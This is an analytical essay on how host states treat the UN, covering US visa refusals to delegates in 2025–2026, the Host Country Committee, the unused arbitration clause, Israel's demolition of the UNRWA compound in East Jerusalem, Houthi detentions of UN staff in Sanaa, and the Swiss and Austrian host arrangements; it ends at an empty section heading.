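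Several American statutes could support the decision in domestic law. The State Department has relied on the Middle East Peace Commitments Act of 2002, citing section 604(a)(1) when it extended the ban for a second year (IANS, *Palestinian envoy slams US for denying visas to PLO members, PA officials*, 2026). If the government finds that the PLO or the Palestinian Authority has broken its commitments, the Act provides for one or more sanctions, including a ban on visas for their members and officials. The department also pointed to commitments described in the PLO Commitments Compliance Act of 1989. That Act does little to justify refusing anyone a visa, because it is a reporting law that requires reports to Congress on whether the PLO keeps promises such as renouncing terrorism.

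The 2002 Act is later than the 1947 Agreement but does not mention it, so it probably would not override the Agreement under the test Judge Palmieri used in 1988. A judge could read it as banning ordinary visits but not travel on UN business. The Act also did not compel the department to deny visas, since the president may waive the sanctions. Abbas addressed the Assembly in person many times while the Act was in force.

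The statute of February 1990, as Congress amended it over Aboutalebi, applies to UN delegates notwithstanding the headquarters agreement, so it would easily pass Palmieri's test. But it requires the president to determine that an individual has engaged in espionage or terrorist activity and may threaten national security. A decision that covers some 80 people because of the offices they hold doesn't appear to rest on such a determination about each of them.

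The Immigration and Nationality Act, the main American immigration law, treats all PLO officials and spokesmen as engaged in terrorist activity, regardless of what they have done. That would cover much of the delegation. But the provision was decades old by 2025, and the government had long used waivers to admit PLO officials on UN business. The Act also allows the Secretary of State to exclude people whose entry could seriously harm American foreign policy. This ground seems closest to the department's real reason, and it is also the hardest to reconcile with section 12.

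None of this would help the United States before an international tribunal, which would start from the treaty. The United States would have to rely on the security reservation, and the ground it gave in 2025 is broader than that reservation. According to The Straits Times, the United States maintains that it can deny visas for security, extremism and foreign policy reasons. Section 6 of the 1947 joint resolution, on which the reservation rests, does not mention foreign policy, and a government does not endanger anyone in New York by taking its neighbour to court in The Hague, even if doing so may annoy the United States.

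### The refusals of 2026

On 26 May 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, chaired a Security Council meeting to which China had asked governments to send senior representatives. Alexander Alimov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, did not attend. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that the United States had not granted Alimov a visa and called this a breach of its duties as host (News Times, *Russia says US did not grant visa for official*, 2026). He told reporters that it insulted Beijing as well as Moscow (The National, 2026).

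Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was also absent. PassBlue's *US blocks VIPs from Iran and Russia* (2026) quotes an Iranian spokesman who blamed "visa issues". The UN's deputy spokesman, Farhan Haq, said he did not know the reason. A State Department official then told reporters that Washington had not prevented the minister from travelling. The Iranian and US accounts could both be true, for instance if a visa was available too late or on terms that Iran would not accept.

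The United States refused more visas in September, before the Assembly's high-level week, when presidents and ministers give speeches. The State Department extended the Palestinian visa ban, citing Palestinian efforts to "internationalise the Israeli-Palestinian conflict", including through cases at international tribunals. In *UNGA81/Palestine*, a statement from its diplomatic service (EEAS), the European Union regretted the decision and urged the United States to reconsider it in light of its obligations as host.

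Alimov again failed to get a visa, which the Kremlin called an unfriendly act, according to Hindustan Times' *US denies visa to Russia's deputy foreign minister ahead of UNGA session* (2026). Iran's president received a visa, but the United States refused part of his delegation and restricted movement and shopping. The shopping limits probably do not breach the 1947 Agreement, which protects travel to the UN and the work done there. It is less clear that the limits on movement comply, since delegates also work in hotels, other countries' missions and the offices of UN agencies.

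General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the army chief who heads Sudan's ruling council, never received the US visa he was waiting for. Keeping him out is a problem even though the charges against him are serious, because UN members have their own procedure for deciding who represents a state, in which the General Assembly examines each delegation's credentials. If an American consulate can decide the question first, the other members never get to decide it. Burhan led a coup in 2021, and the US Treasury sanctioned him in January 2025, accusing his forces of attacking civilians and obstructing aid. Sky News Arabia's *تأشيرة البرهان..لماذا ترفض واشنطن منح الشرعية لجنرال انقلابي* sets out the moral case for keeping him out at length. On this view, a speech at the UN would let him pose as a legitimate president. The channel broadcasts from Abu Dhabi, and Sudan's army accuses the Emirati government of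 arming its enemy in the civil war, so the channel can be expected to make the case against him as strongly as it can.

Michael Bociurkiw, a journalist who covers the Assembly, reports in *The Great UN Guest-List Purge* (2026) that there were fewer African voices in New York than in past years. He writes that Uganda, which usually sends 30 to 50 officials, sent five, while many Colombians attended. Colombia's new president had Donald Trump's endorsement, whereas in 2025 the United States revoked the visa of his left-wing predecessor, Gustavo Petro, during the Assembly. Bociurkiw relies partly on unnamed contacts and his own impressions, so this is thin evidence for a general trend. If he is right about Colombia, though, visas followed bilateral relations, which section 12 is meant to prevent.

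### Delay as refusal

A consulate can keep a delegate away without refusing a visa by accepting the application, asking for more time and leaving the file open until the meeting ends. Section 13 requires visas to be granted "as promptly as possible" but sets no deadline. The delegate has no refusal to challenge, and the meeting is over by the time anyone can show that the delay was unreasonable.

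Igor Barinov, who led Russia's delegation to the UN's forum on indigenous issues in 2023, got his visa after the forum had opened. He arrived for the second week, when he could no longer address the forum and the other heads of delegation had gone home. In the same period Venezuela applied for nine visas and received three. Venezuela's delegate said the United States had rejected one without explanation and left five pending.

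The US delegate told the Committee in 2023 that his mission had contacted the Russians weeks before some meetings to urge them to file visa applications on time. When Russia complained about two delegates to a commission on social development, he answered that their visas would have been ready a couple of days after the opening. Nobody collected them, and Russia withdrew the applications. A policy of deliberate delay could also produce visas that late, so an outsider without the consular file cannot tell whether the cause was late filing or deliberate delay.

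Visa delays also make it hard for diplomats who already live in New York to leave the country and return. Some hold single-entry visas, so a diplomat who flies home for a funeral needs a new one to come back. In March 2023 Russia said that 37 members of its mission and 49 relatives were waiting for renewals, with an average wait of nearly five months. By June, 15 people had waited for more than a year. An Iranian diplomat waited nine months for a visa that would let him visit his sick mother and return to work. Iran has no American embassy, so its delegates have to collect their visas in Vienna, which can make them miss several days of a meeting.

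A full count of refusals is impossible. The United States treats individual files as confidential, and applications that are pending or withdrawn may not be recorded as refusals. Governments that expect a refusal may send someone else or not apply, and those on good terms with Washington have little reason to complain in public. The available evidence therefore consists of complaints from aggrieved states and percentages from the United States.

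The United States reported in 2023 that it had issued 99 per cent of the visas for that year's high-level week, according to the United Nations' *Taking Up Report, Sixth Committee Speakers Welcome Host Country's Progress Issuing Visas*. There is no particular reason to doubt the figure, but it combines all countries and counts a foreign minister's visa the same as a press officer's. A host could therefore refuse the most important person from each of a dozen governments and still report 99 per cent.

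### The Host Country Committee

The General Assembly set up the Host Country Committee in 1971. It is the only UN body with a mandate to consider how the United States carries out the 1947 Agreement. Its 19 members include the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China and Cuba. Iran and Venezuela, which complain as much as any other country, are not on the 2023 membership list, but any interested delegation may attend and speak as an observer. Cyprus has supplied the chair in recent years. The United States helps to manage the Committee, even though it hears complaints about the United States, because a US representative attends the meetings of the small group of officers who run it.

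The United States wants a delegation with a visa problem to go first to the Host Country Affairs Section of the American mission. If that fails, the delegation can raise the matter in the Committee, which met four times in 2023 and six times in the year to October 2025. The American delegate answers, other states comment, and sometimes a UN lawyer explains the Secretariat's position. The Committee cannot demand a visa file. Its annual report contains a long summary of what each speaker said, followed by a few pages of recommendations.

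The Committee adopts its report by consensus, so every sentence of the recommendations has to be acceptable to the United States. In *Statement by the Chair*, Maria Michail (2025), the Cypriot ambassador who chaired the Committee, said that informal talks on the text took more than three weeks, ran past their deadline and ended three days before the Committee adopted the report on 24 October 2025. She called the result the best possible outcome in "the present circumstances", which suggests that she was disappointed.

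The report then goes to the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, where all UN members may speak. The committee prepares a draft resolution for the Assembly. It adopted the draft without a vote on 21 November 2025, according to the UN meeting summaries *Sixth Committee (Legal)*, and UN records show that it did the same in 2024. The Assembly can then express concern, urge and recommend, but it cannot compel the United States to issue a visa.

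Texts that need everyone's agreement tend to combine criticism with praise. News Made Clear's *UN delegations raise concerns over US visa decisions* (2026) describes a 2025 resolution in which the Assembly expressed serious concern about visas that the host country had denied, withheld or issued late. The resolution also said that the share of applicants left without a visa had fallen, but not by how much.

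The Committee is more useful for small problems. France told it in 2023 that French diplomats also had visa problems, and that talks always solved them. The European Union acknowledged that the United States had made progress on issuing and renewing visas. Singapore, which is not an adversary of the United States, praised the Secretary-General for raising the matter with Russia's foreign minister, but warned that visas were a responsibility and not a favour. Syria's delegate said that the United States behaved "as if it was managing a hotel". A state whose application is stuck in the bureaucracy can expect some help, but one that the White House has decided to exclude can only complain and have its complaint recorded in the Committee's report.

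In resolution 80/172, the General Assembly asked the Host Country Committee to consider further measures to improve its own effectiveness, according to the page for the 2026 session in the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*.

### The arbitration that nobody starts

The 1947 Agreement contains a stronger procedure, arbitration under section 21, which the UN has not used since 1988. As complaints accumulated, the debate in the Host Country Committee shifted from individual cases to whether the Secretary-General should invoke section 21.

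During the General Assembly session that began in 2019, the UN Legal Counsel confirmed that the people listed in section 11 have an "unrestricted right" to enter the United States in order to reach the headquarters district. Fleischhauer had taken the same position over Arafat, and the European Union took note of this position in a 2020 debate. In resolution 74/195, the Assembly contemplated using section 21 if talks did not resolve the problems within a reasonable and finite period.

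Nobody had defined the period, and in January 2020 Iran's delegate asked whether eight months of living under restrictions was not long enough and, if not, what would be. Cuba asked the Legal Counsel for a time frame and for what the UN's talks with the United States had achieved. Both countries insisted that the Secretary-General already had his mandate. Russia argued that so many visa problems had gone unresolved for so long that a dispute between the UN and the host country already existed.

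Iran also complained that the United States had forced diplomats who lived in Westchester County, north of the city, to move, and that US rules cut Iranian staff off from universities and training courses. Cuba said that its diplomats and their families could not leave Manhattan. Debate on travel limits fills about nineteen of the fifty pages of the Committee's 2020 report. The United States holds that its treaty obligations don't cover such limits, because they don't stop anyone from reaching the UN. This is a fair reading for a diplomat who never needs to leave Midtown, but it gets weaker as the permitted area shrinks.

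Russia also complains about an estate at Upper Brookville on Long Island. The Obama administration closed it to Russian staff in December 2016, saying Russia had used it for intelligence work. Russia maintains that the estate belongs to its UN mission and is therefore off limits to American agents. The legal question is whether a country house that diplomats use for recreation counts as mission premises. Arbitrators could settle this more easily than most visa cases, because the dispute doesn't concern a meeting that could end before they decide.

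By 2023 about twelve of the report's forty pages dealt with section 21. Venezuela called it the only way forward, and Russia said that three outright refusals since the Committee's previous meeting were enough to trigger it. The demand came up again on 6 November 2026, when the Sixth Committee discussed the Host Country Committee's latest report. Sudan asked the Secretary-General to activate section 21 under resolution 80/172, according to allAfrica's *Soudan*. It also wanted the UN to officially document the al-Burhan affair, circulate the correspondence to all members and obtain guarantees that it would not happen again.

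News Made Clear, a site that drafts its articles with AI, summarised the same debate from a UN press release. It reported that the Palestinian observer complained of a second year of visa refusals, and that Iran, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, objected to visa denials and limits on movement. According to the site, the American delegate said her government took its obligations seriously and invited missions to contact the US mission with any concerns, but did not discuss the Palestinian or Sudanese cases. The site's account of the Sudanese case matches allAfrica's report, and the rest closely resembles what the same delegations had said in earlier years.

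The UN has not gone to arbitration partly because the states that want it cannot start it. Section 21 covers disputes between the UN and the United States, so Iran or Sudan has to persuade the Secretary-General to act. He can answer that negotiation must fail first, and he can always hold another round. In 2025 Michail was still thanking him and his Legal Counsel for their continuing engagement with senior American officials. The International Court of Justice was less demanding in 1988, when it accepted that the Secretary-General had exhausted his chances of negotiating within weeks of invoking section 21.

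The Assembly could instruct the Secretary-General more firmly. But its host-country resolutions usually pass without a vote, and a text the United States will agree to is unlikely to order him to bring a case against it. The majority could insist on a vote, as it did twice in March 1988 over the PLO mission. Governments that dislike the visa refusals may still prefer an agreed text, because the United States then accepts at least some criticism.

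The likely results of a case also give the UN reason to hesitate. The United States declined to name an arbitrator in 1988 even after the Court had unanimously found that it was obliged to arbitrate, and section 21 provides no way around such a refusal. If a tribunal did sit, it could well adopt a reading like Reisman's, in which the host may exclude a visitor who poses a real danger. The UN would then have to give up its claim that the right of entry is unrestricted. The United States is also the largest contributor to the UN's budget, which probably affects a Secretary-General's legal judgment, though none is likely to say so.

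Waiting also weakens the UN's legal position. In 1988 the American delegate defended the Arafat refusal by listing earlier refusals to which, she said, the UN had not objected. Each year that the UN complains without bringing a case adds to the refusals the United States can cite. The Palestinian ban would also make a better test case than most, because the United States has published its reasons and they have little to do with security.

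### Speaking by video

The Assembly moved to Geneva to hear Arafat in 1988, but in 2025 it stayed in New York. On 19 September it voted 145 to 5, with six abstentions, to let Abbas address the high-level debate in a pre-recorded video, according to Global Issues' *UN backs Abbas video address after US visa refusal* (2025). Israel, Nauru, Palau and Paraguay joined the United States in voting against.

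The Assembly did the same on 17 September 2026, this time by 152 votes to 3. Israel and Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Colombia, Honduras, Panama and Peru abstained, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN approves Abbas video address after US visa refusal*. The permission for the general debate covers one session and, by its own terms, sets no precedent. The resolution also allows Abbas and other senior Palestinian officials to take part by video in UN meetings and conferences during 2027 if the United States keeps them out.

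This works fairly well for a speech. Delegates in the hall hear the president's words in the week when world attention is on the UN, and the vote itself embarrasses the host. Riyad Mansour, the Palestinian envoy in New York, was there to thank the majority. Abdullah Abu Shawesh, the Palestinian ambassador to India, told IANS that Palestine had been "fully represented" because so many other leaders raised its cause, but in the same interview he complained that the United States was acting as if it owned the UN.

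However, a speaker who sends a recording cannot respond to the previous speech, and ministers also come for meetings. Araghchi had planned to see the Secretary-General as well as attend the Council in May 2026. A president in New York for the high-level week can meet other leaders in person, often without the publicity of a state visit. Mansour can arrange such meetings, but he cannot make concessions on Abbas's authority without consulting him first.

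Absence does more harm in the working groups, where delegates settle the wording of texts in side rooms. No Assembly majority will pass a special resolution to let one counsellor join a drafting session remotely from Moscow. Russia told the Committee in 2023 that it had been absent or understaffed at sessions on cyber security, the limits of the continental shelf, peacekeepers' equipment and trade law. The United States disputed part of the list.

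Some bodies can also refuse to start without the missing delegate. In 2020 the UN's Disarmament Commission postponed its organisational meeting because Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian arms control official, had no visa. Such a delay puts some pressure on the host, but it also stops the work of the delegates who did get in.

Video participation spares other delegations the disruption of moving a meeting, so it also puts less pressure on the United States. In 1988 the Assembly moved a whole meeting out of the United States to hold its debate. In 2026 the United States lost one vote, and the session went ahead in Manhattan as planned. The Assembly also allowed for video meetings throughout 2027, so it was already preparing for more visa refusals.

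## UN premises in East Jerusalem and Sanaa

In East Jerusalem and in Sanaa, the capital of Yemen, those who controlled the territory entered UN buildings, although the General Convention makes UN premises inviolable. The United States, by contrast, can refuse a visa without entering UN premises.

### The UNRWA compound

The UN Relief and Works Agency for Palestine Refugees (UNRWA) has run schools, clinics and relief programmes since 1950. Its compound in Sheikh Jarrah, which the UN calls its East Jerusalem headquarters, housed its West Bank field office. Israel captured East Jerusalem in June 1967 and later annexed it. Also in June 1967, Israel and UNRWA exchanged letters in which Israel agreed to protect the agency's staff, installations and property, and accepted that the General Convention governed their relations.

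Relations between Israel and UNRWA collapsed after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Israel accused UNRWA employees of taking part and said Hamas had infiltrated the agency. The UN investigated 19 employees. It dismissed nine who might have been involved and found insufficient evidence, or none, against the other ten. In May 2024 the Israel Land Authority ordered UNRWA to leave the compound within 30 days, saying the agency occupied state land without consent. It also demanded 27 million shekels, about $7 million, according to JNS's *Work begins to convert former UNRWA HQ into IDF site* (2026).

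The Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed two laws on 28 October 2024. One ended the 1967 arrangement and barred Israeli officials from any contact with UNRWA, so the agency could no longer raise complaints with the government. The other banned UNRWA from running an office or providing services in Israel's sovereign territory, which Israel considers to include East Jerusalem.

On 24 January 2025, Israel told the Secretary-General that UNRWA had to leave its East Jerusalem premises by 30 January. UNRWA replied in a statement on the UN website (2025) that Israel had joined the General Convention without reservations and enacted its provisions in domestic law. The agency left anyway. According to Jerusalem Story, Israel would not renew the foreign employees' visas, so they relocated to Amman, while local staff transferred to West Bank offices.

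Israeli police and city officials entered the UNRWA compound in East Jerusalem on 8 December 2025. UN Geneva (2025) reported that they pulled down the UN flag and raised an Israeli one. IMEMC, a pro-Palestinian news site, reported that they also seized equipment and documents. The city said UNRWA owed 11 million shekels in property tax, according to L'Orient Today. The General Convention exempts the UN from direct taxes, so the bill was a weak reason to enter even if the city had calculated it correctly.

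Three weeks later the Knesset amended the law by 59 votes to 7. The amendments barred electricity and water companies from supplying any property registered in UNRWA's name and allowed the state to take over land, according to a parliamentary press release reproduced in Human Rights Voices' *Approved in final readings* (2025). The New Arab's *Israel strips UNRWA immunity in 'outrageous', 'systematic' bid to crush agency* (2025) reported that they also removed the agency's immunity. Secretary-General António Guterres replied that the General Convention still applied to UNRWA and that Israel must repeal the amendments (United Nations, 2025).

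The demolition at UNRWA's Sheikh Jarrah compound began on 20 January 2026. Israeli forces made the private guards leave and confiscated devices, and an excavator then razed several large buildings, according to *Israel demolishes structures inside UNRWA compound* (Oelofse, 2026). Guterres had told the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a letter twelve days earlier that the site remained UN premises. After the demolition began, he asked Israel to stop and return the compound (United Nations, 2026, *Condemning in 'Strongest Terms' Demolition of UN Palestine Refugee Agency Sheikh Jarrah*). Eleven foreign ministers, including those of Britain, France and Japan, condemned the demolition in a joint statement (UK government, 2026).

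Israel did not return the UN premises in East Jerusalem. In May the government approved plans for an army museum, a recruitment office and an office for the defence minister on the site. Conversion work started on 18 October. On 1 December Defence Minister Israel Katz posted photographs and said his ministry was moving quickly to finish the demolition, according to JNS's *Katz* (2026).

### The advisory opinion of October 2025

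The International Court of Justice gave its opinion on UN premises in *Obligations of Israel in Relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025) on 22 October, before the police entered in December. The General Assembly had requested the opinion in 2024, after the two laws passed.

The judges accepted that the UN needs Israel's consent to work on Israel's own territory. In occupied territory, which in their view includes East Jerusalem, Israel has no sovereignty and so cannot decide alone whether the UN may stay. Israel must also respect the UN's immunities there because it exercises control, and armed conflict does not suspend that duty.

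The Court looked at what the UN does in a building to decide whether it counts as UN premises. A school or clinic qualifies if its work is part of UNRWA's mandate. If the UN may have lost control of a building during fighting, the UN itself determines whether the building is still its premises, and states may set that determination aside only for "the most compelling reasons".

Israel had argued that UNRWA was no longer neutral. The Court replied that a member state with such a complaint must use the procedures in the Convention and may not revoke the immunities itself. The state can ask the UN to investigate and ask the Secretary-General to waive an employee's immunity. If the state and the UN still disagree, the legal question goes to the Court. Ten of the eleven judges agreed that Israel must respect the inviolability of UN premises, including UNRWA's, and Vice-President Julia Sebutinde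 voted against.

The Assembly had asked only what these obligations were, so the Court did not rule that Israel had broken them. Israel's foreign ministry said it "categorically rejects" the opinion, according to UN News' *Israel is obliged to let aid flow into Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2025).

### Israel's case

After the demolition began, the ministry said that Israel owned the compound, that UNRWA had already stopped working there, and that the compound therefore had no immunity, according to Al-Monitor (2026). In a longer version of the statement in Israel National News, the ministry also said that the seizure only carried out existing legislation and that UNRWA employees had taken part in the October 7 massacre.

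The Convention protects the UN's premises whether or not the UN owns the land. Many UN bodies rent their offices, for example, and their landlords cannot send in the police. UNRWA USA (2026), a charity that raises money for the agency, disputes that Israel owns the property, but ownership has little bearing on whether the premises are protected.

The argument that the site was empty is weaker still, because UNRWA had left on Israel's orders. If expelling the occupants ended inviolability, any host state could escape the rule that way. Even if the compound was no longer UN premises, the Convention still protected the equipment and files inside as UN property.

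Israel's better argument is that it can withdraw its consent to UNRWA's presence. It could do so if East Jerusalem were Israeli territory, though it would still have to consult the UN about the departure and leave UN property alone. The legal dispute over the compound is therefore largely about who is sovereign in East Jerusalem. The Security Council declared Israel's claim to sovereignty there null and void in 1980, and the Court relied on that.

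*The UN in the Line of Fire* (2026), a commentary on the German international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, considers the opinion largely well-founded but ambiguous in places, and concentrates on the treatment of UN premises. The Court did not specify, for example, who judges whether a state's reasons for overriding the UN's determination are compelling enough, and during a war the state will probably judge that for itself.

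### The Israeli courts

In 1988 a federal judge in New York kept the PLO mission open by interpreting an American statute as not applying to it. The Israeli laws leave far less room for such an interpretation because they name UNRWA and ban its operations outright. Ten Palestinian refugees and two Israeli human rights groups, Adalah and Gisha, challenged the laws in the Israeli Supreme Court in January 2025. Adalah's *Shaher Alqam v. The Knesset et al. (Challenge to Israel’s anti-UNRWA Laws)* collects the filings.

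After the demolition had begun, the court refused to halt it while the case was pending and told the petitioners to file an updated petition, according to The New Arab. The state argued in writing that the December amendment, which gave it the power to seize two specific compounds, served the purpose of the earlier laws and caused no new constitutional injury, The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported. At a hearing on 3 August 2026, the judges suggested that the petitioners withdraw and did not rule on whether the laws were constitutional, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). The petitioners withdrew but reserved the right to return to court, according to Adalah's *Israeli Supreme Court Petition Against Anti-UNRWA Laws Withdrawn* (2026).

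### A seizure with staff still inside

Three weeks after the hearing, Israeli forces took over another UNRWA site, the Kalandia Training Centre. The National's *Israel swoops on UNRWA training centre in East Jerusalem* (2026) attributed the order to Netanyahu. Staff were in the building preparing for the school year. According to Rosenberg's *UN threatens to sue Israel over seizure of UNRWA facility in Jerusalem* (2026), Guterres counted this as the fifth unauthorised entry since May.

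Israel and UNRWA disagreed over title to the plot. Israel said the Jewish National Fund, which buys and manages land, had owned it since 1937. UNRWA said Jordan had made it available in 1952, when Jordan controlled the area.

Guterres warned Netanyahu that the dispute could go to the International Court of Justice under section 30 of the General Convention. Only states can be parties to a case there, so the UN would instead request another advisory opinion, which under section 30 would be decisive. The October 2025 opinion appears to have been an ordinary, non-binding one, since the Assembly noted in its request only that a difference under the Convention "may exist". A section 30 opinion would be harder for Israel to dismiss, but no one would enforce it, and the city had already begun turning the centre into a school complex.

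### The detentions in Sanaa

The Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, have controlled Sanaa since 2014. Yemen's internationally recognised government is based in Aden. In June 2024 the Houthis seized 13 UN employees in a series of raids, and have since detained many more. They accuse the detainees of espionage without providing evidence, according to Arab News' *Houthi detentions mean aid is ‘untenable’ in militia-held Yemen, UN says*. The UN rejects the charge.

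In August 2024 the Houthis took over the Sanaa office of the UN human rights agency, after making local staff hand over keys, documents, furniture and vehicles. In October 2025 they entered a UN compound in the city's Hada district, held 20 employees there for questioning, and took phones, computers and servers. They left the compound after a few days and let foreign staff fly out.

The UN counted 73 of its staff in detention in June 2026, according to Khabar Agency's *UN Reports 73 Staff Detained by Houthis, Demands Immediate Release* (2026). By early November the figure was 70, plus five former employees, according to The New Arab's *UN accused of failing to protect Yemeni staff after employee dies*. The Houthis had released two people in October, and the third person no longer counted appears to be Mohammad el Shami, a human rights employee detained since June 2024, whose death became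 public on 31 October.

El Shami's family had not been allowed to visit or speak to him. They said he had died about a month before they learned of his death, while the US embassy accused the Houthis of keeping his body in a morgue for months. The UN asked for an independent investigation and access to the other detainees, according to Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026). El Shami was the second UN employee known to have died in Houthi custody. The first, Ahmed Ba'alawi of the World Food Programme, died in February 2025, 18 days after his arrest.

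In August 2026 the Houthis transferred at least six detainees, including a UN employee and a UN consultant, to a criminal prosecutor in Sanaa, according to Human Rights Watch's *Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen* (2026). A UN official's immunity would not cover spying, but the Secretary-General determines which acts count as official. The International Court of Justice held in 2025 that states must give his view the greatest weight. Yemeni UN staff have the same protection as foreign staff, unless they are paid by the hour.

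### A treaty partner without control

The UN's usual legal remedies are poorly suited to dealing with the Houthis, who hold the prisoners in Sanaa but have no seat at the UN and have not signed the relevant treaties. The government in Aden represents Yemen at the UN and is responsible for its treaty obligations, but it cannot free the prisoners. A section 30 request would produce an opinion addressed to Yemen, which the Houthis could say does not bind them.

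The 2025 opinion helps the UN somewhat because the Court said that all parties to hostilities must respect UN premises. The Court was discussing Gaza, where Hamas is one of those parties, so the statement seems to cover armed groups. The judges did not explain how a treaty among states binds such a group. In el Shami's case, the UN also relied on human rights law, which requires anyone who detains people to treat them humanely.

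In practice the UN has to bargain with the Houthis and ask others to put pressure on them. Its deputy spokesman, Farhan Haq, said it had appealed to the Security Council and to countries with influence, but "we haven't received the results we needed" (Yeni Şafak, *UN condemns broadcast of coerced statement*, 2026). He was responding to a Houthi video of a detained employee making a statement that Haq called visibly forced.

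The UN could also apply pressure by withholding aid, and it has described deliveries in Houthi areas as "untenable" while the detentions last. But withholding aid would harm hungry civilians long before it affected the Houthi leadership.

### Legal and physical protection

| | UNRWA compound | Sanaa |
|---|---|---|
| People | International staff lost their visas and left | 70 current and five former staff in detention in November 2026, and two deaths in custody |
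| Equipment and records | Equipment, documents and devices | Documents, vehicles, phones, computers and servers |
| What the UN did | Protested and obtained an advisory opinion | Protested, negotiated and asked other governments to intervene |
| What it recovered | None of the compound | Two detainees in October 2026 |

Inviolability is a duty that officials owe to the UN, which has a legal claim when they break it. The UN can demand the property back, ask for compensation and keep insisting that the land is still its premises, as Guterres does over the compound. The claim will not lapse when the army museum opens, and it could matter in a later settlement. But it gives the UN no physical means of stopping a demolition, such as walls, armed guards or distance. At the compound, the UN had only some private guards, whom Israeli forces removed.

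Moving people out in advance protected them better than protest did. None of UNRWA's office staff were at the compound when the demolition crews came. Their absence let Israel argue that the site was empty, but UNRWA would probably have lost the building even if they had stayed. Staff did stay at Kalandia, and Israel still seized the centre, though seven months later. In Sanaa, more than two years of appeals have secured few releases, and the UN is still asking where some of its people are.

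Evacuation is harder for local staff. UNRWA could send its foreign employees to Amman, but a Yemeni UN employee with a family in Sanaa cannot easily move to another duty station. The New Arab reports criticism that the UN treats its Yemeni staff differently from foreigners. Withdrawal also ends the office's work, which may be what the authorities wanted. Guterres said in September 2026 that Israel had forcibly closed UNRWA schools and clinics in East Jerusalem and no longer gave the agency's workers visas (ABC Color, *Guterres denuncia ataques en Gaza y urge apoyo a la agencia*, 2026).

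Records are easier to save, since an office can copy its files abroad before anyone threatens it. Israeli officials took documents in December 2025, more than ten months after UNRWA left, which suggests that the agency had not removed everything. Keeping a copy in Amman prevents the loss of a file but does not stop someone else from reading the original. Exposure may be the greater danger in Sanaa, because a human rights office's papers can identify the people who complained to it.

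## Switzerland and Austria as neutral hosts

A neutral state keeps out of other countries' wars and joins no military alliance. Hosts often interfere with international organisations because of quarrels with particular governments or movements, and a neutral state should have fewer such quarrels, which makes it an attractive host. When the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa in 1988, the General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva. Switzerland had by then hosted international bodies for more than a century, although it did not join the UN until 2002.

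### How Vienna became a UN city

Austria became a host later than Switzerland. After the Allied occupation ended in 1955, Austria declared itself permanently neutral that autumn and joined the UN in December. Two years later the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert material to weapons, settled in Vienna. The agency and Austria adopted their headquarters agreement on 11 December 1957, according to the Centre for International Law's *1957 Agreement Between the IAEA and the Republic of Austria* (1957).

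Austria suited the IAEA, which both superpowers had to trust. The University of Vienna's *Austria and the IAEA* notes that the country has never had nuclear weapons, proposed a programme to build them or joined an alliance with a state that has them. Sweden and Switzerland were also neutral, but both studied building a bomb in those years.

Austria had its own reasons for wanting the agency. The House of Austrian History's *Vienna International Centre* describes hosting as an "insurance policy" for a small country between rival nuclear powers, presumably because both blocs would hesitate to endanger a city full of their own diplomats. Nobody attacked Austria, but it is impossible to know whether hosting was a reason. The economic return is easier to see, and Vindobona's *Headquarters Agreement*, a collection of news items from Vienna, put it in 2021 at 19,000 jobs and €1.35 billion a year.

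The IAEA first worked from the Grand Hotel on the Ringstrasse. The IAEA's *The Agency's Permanent Headquarters in the Donaupark* records that in early 1967 Austria offered it and the UN's industrial development body a permanent site of 160,000 square metres beside the Danube, seven kilometres from the city centre. The complex opened in August 1979 as the Vienna International Centre. According to UN Vienna's *History of the Vienna International Centre*, it cost about €640 million, of which the national government paid 65 per cent and the city the rest. It has about 4,500 offices. The rent is one schilling a year for 99 years, or roughly €7 in total.

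The organisations pay for maintenance and running costs, which are substantial for a complex of that size. The length of the lease matters as much as the price. A host that renews a low rent every few years can threaten to raise it, whereas Austria committed itself until the late 2070s. The centre's land is still Austrian, just as the UN's site in Manhattan is American, and Austrian police stay out because the premises are inviolable. UN Vienna's description of the centre as having "extraterritorial status" is therefore imprecise.

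### What Switzerland gives

Switzerland sets out most of what it offers international organisations in one statute, the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Privileges, Immunities and Facilities and the Financial Subsidies* (2007), known as the Host State Act. It took effect on 1 January 2008. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Host State Act*, parliament wanted a host policy that was more transparent, more predictable and better suited to Swiss interests.

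The Act lists thirteen kinds of body that may receive privileges, from intergovernmental organisations to arbitration tribunals and one-off conferences. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, can make their premises and archives inviolable and grant them immunity from legal process, tax exemptions and freedom from Swiss entry rules. It decides case by case and can set a time limit. A body qualifies only if it is not for profit, works in international relations, serves an internationally useful purpose and is of "special interest to Switzerland".

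Non-governmental organisations can receive funding under the Act, but not immunities. When the Federal Council negotiates a headquarters agreement, the Act also requires it to ensure that the organisation has a proper way of settling contract disputes and other private claims against the organisation.

Article 31, the clause most favourable to the host, allows the Federal Council to revoke a body's privileges or rescind the agreement if it finds that the body has abused those privileges. This power is in tension with the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on UNRWA, under which a member state may not revoke UN immunities itself, but the two are probably compatible because Article 1 leaves privileges under international law unaffected. A UN agency in Geneva can therefore rely on its treaties, while a body whose privileges rest only on a Federal Council decision has much less protection.

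Much of the financial help goes into buildings. The Confederation can make interest-free loans, repayable within 50 years, through FIPOI, a Geneva foundation. In 2020 it approved a loan of CHF95.6 million to demolish and rebuild part of the headquarters of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council approves loan to finance demolition and reconstruction of ITU headquarters*, 2020). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was to get a loan of CHF9.9 million at a preferential rate over 30 years (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council to provide loan for renovation of ICRC HQ building*, 2016).

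These terms are much better than those the United States offered the UN in 2005. A $1.2 billion loan at 5.54 per cent, repaid in equal yearly instalments over 30 years, would have cost the UN about $2.5 billion in all. An organisation that borrowed CHF95.6 million on the best Swiss terms would pay no interest and would repay about CHF1.9 million a year for 50 years.

### Geneva under pressure

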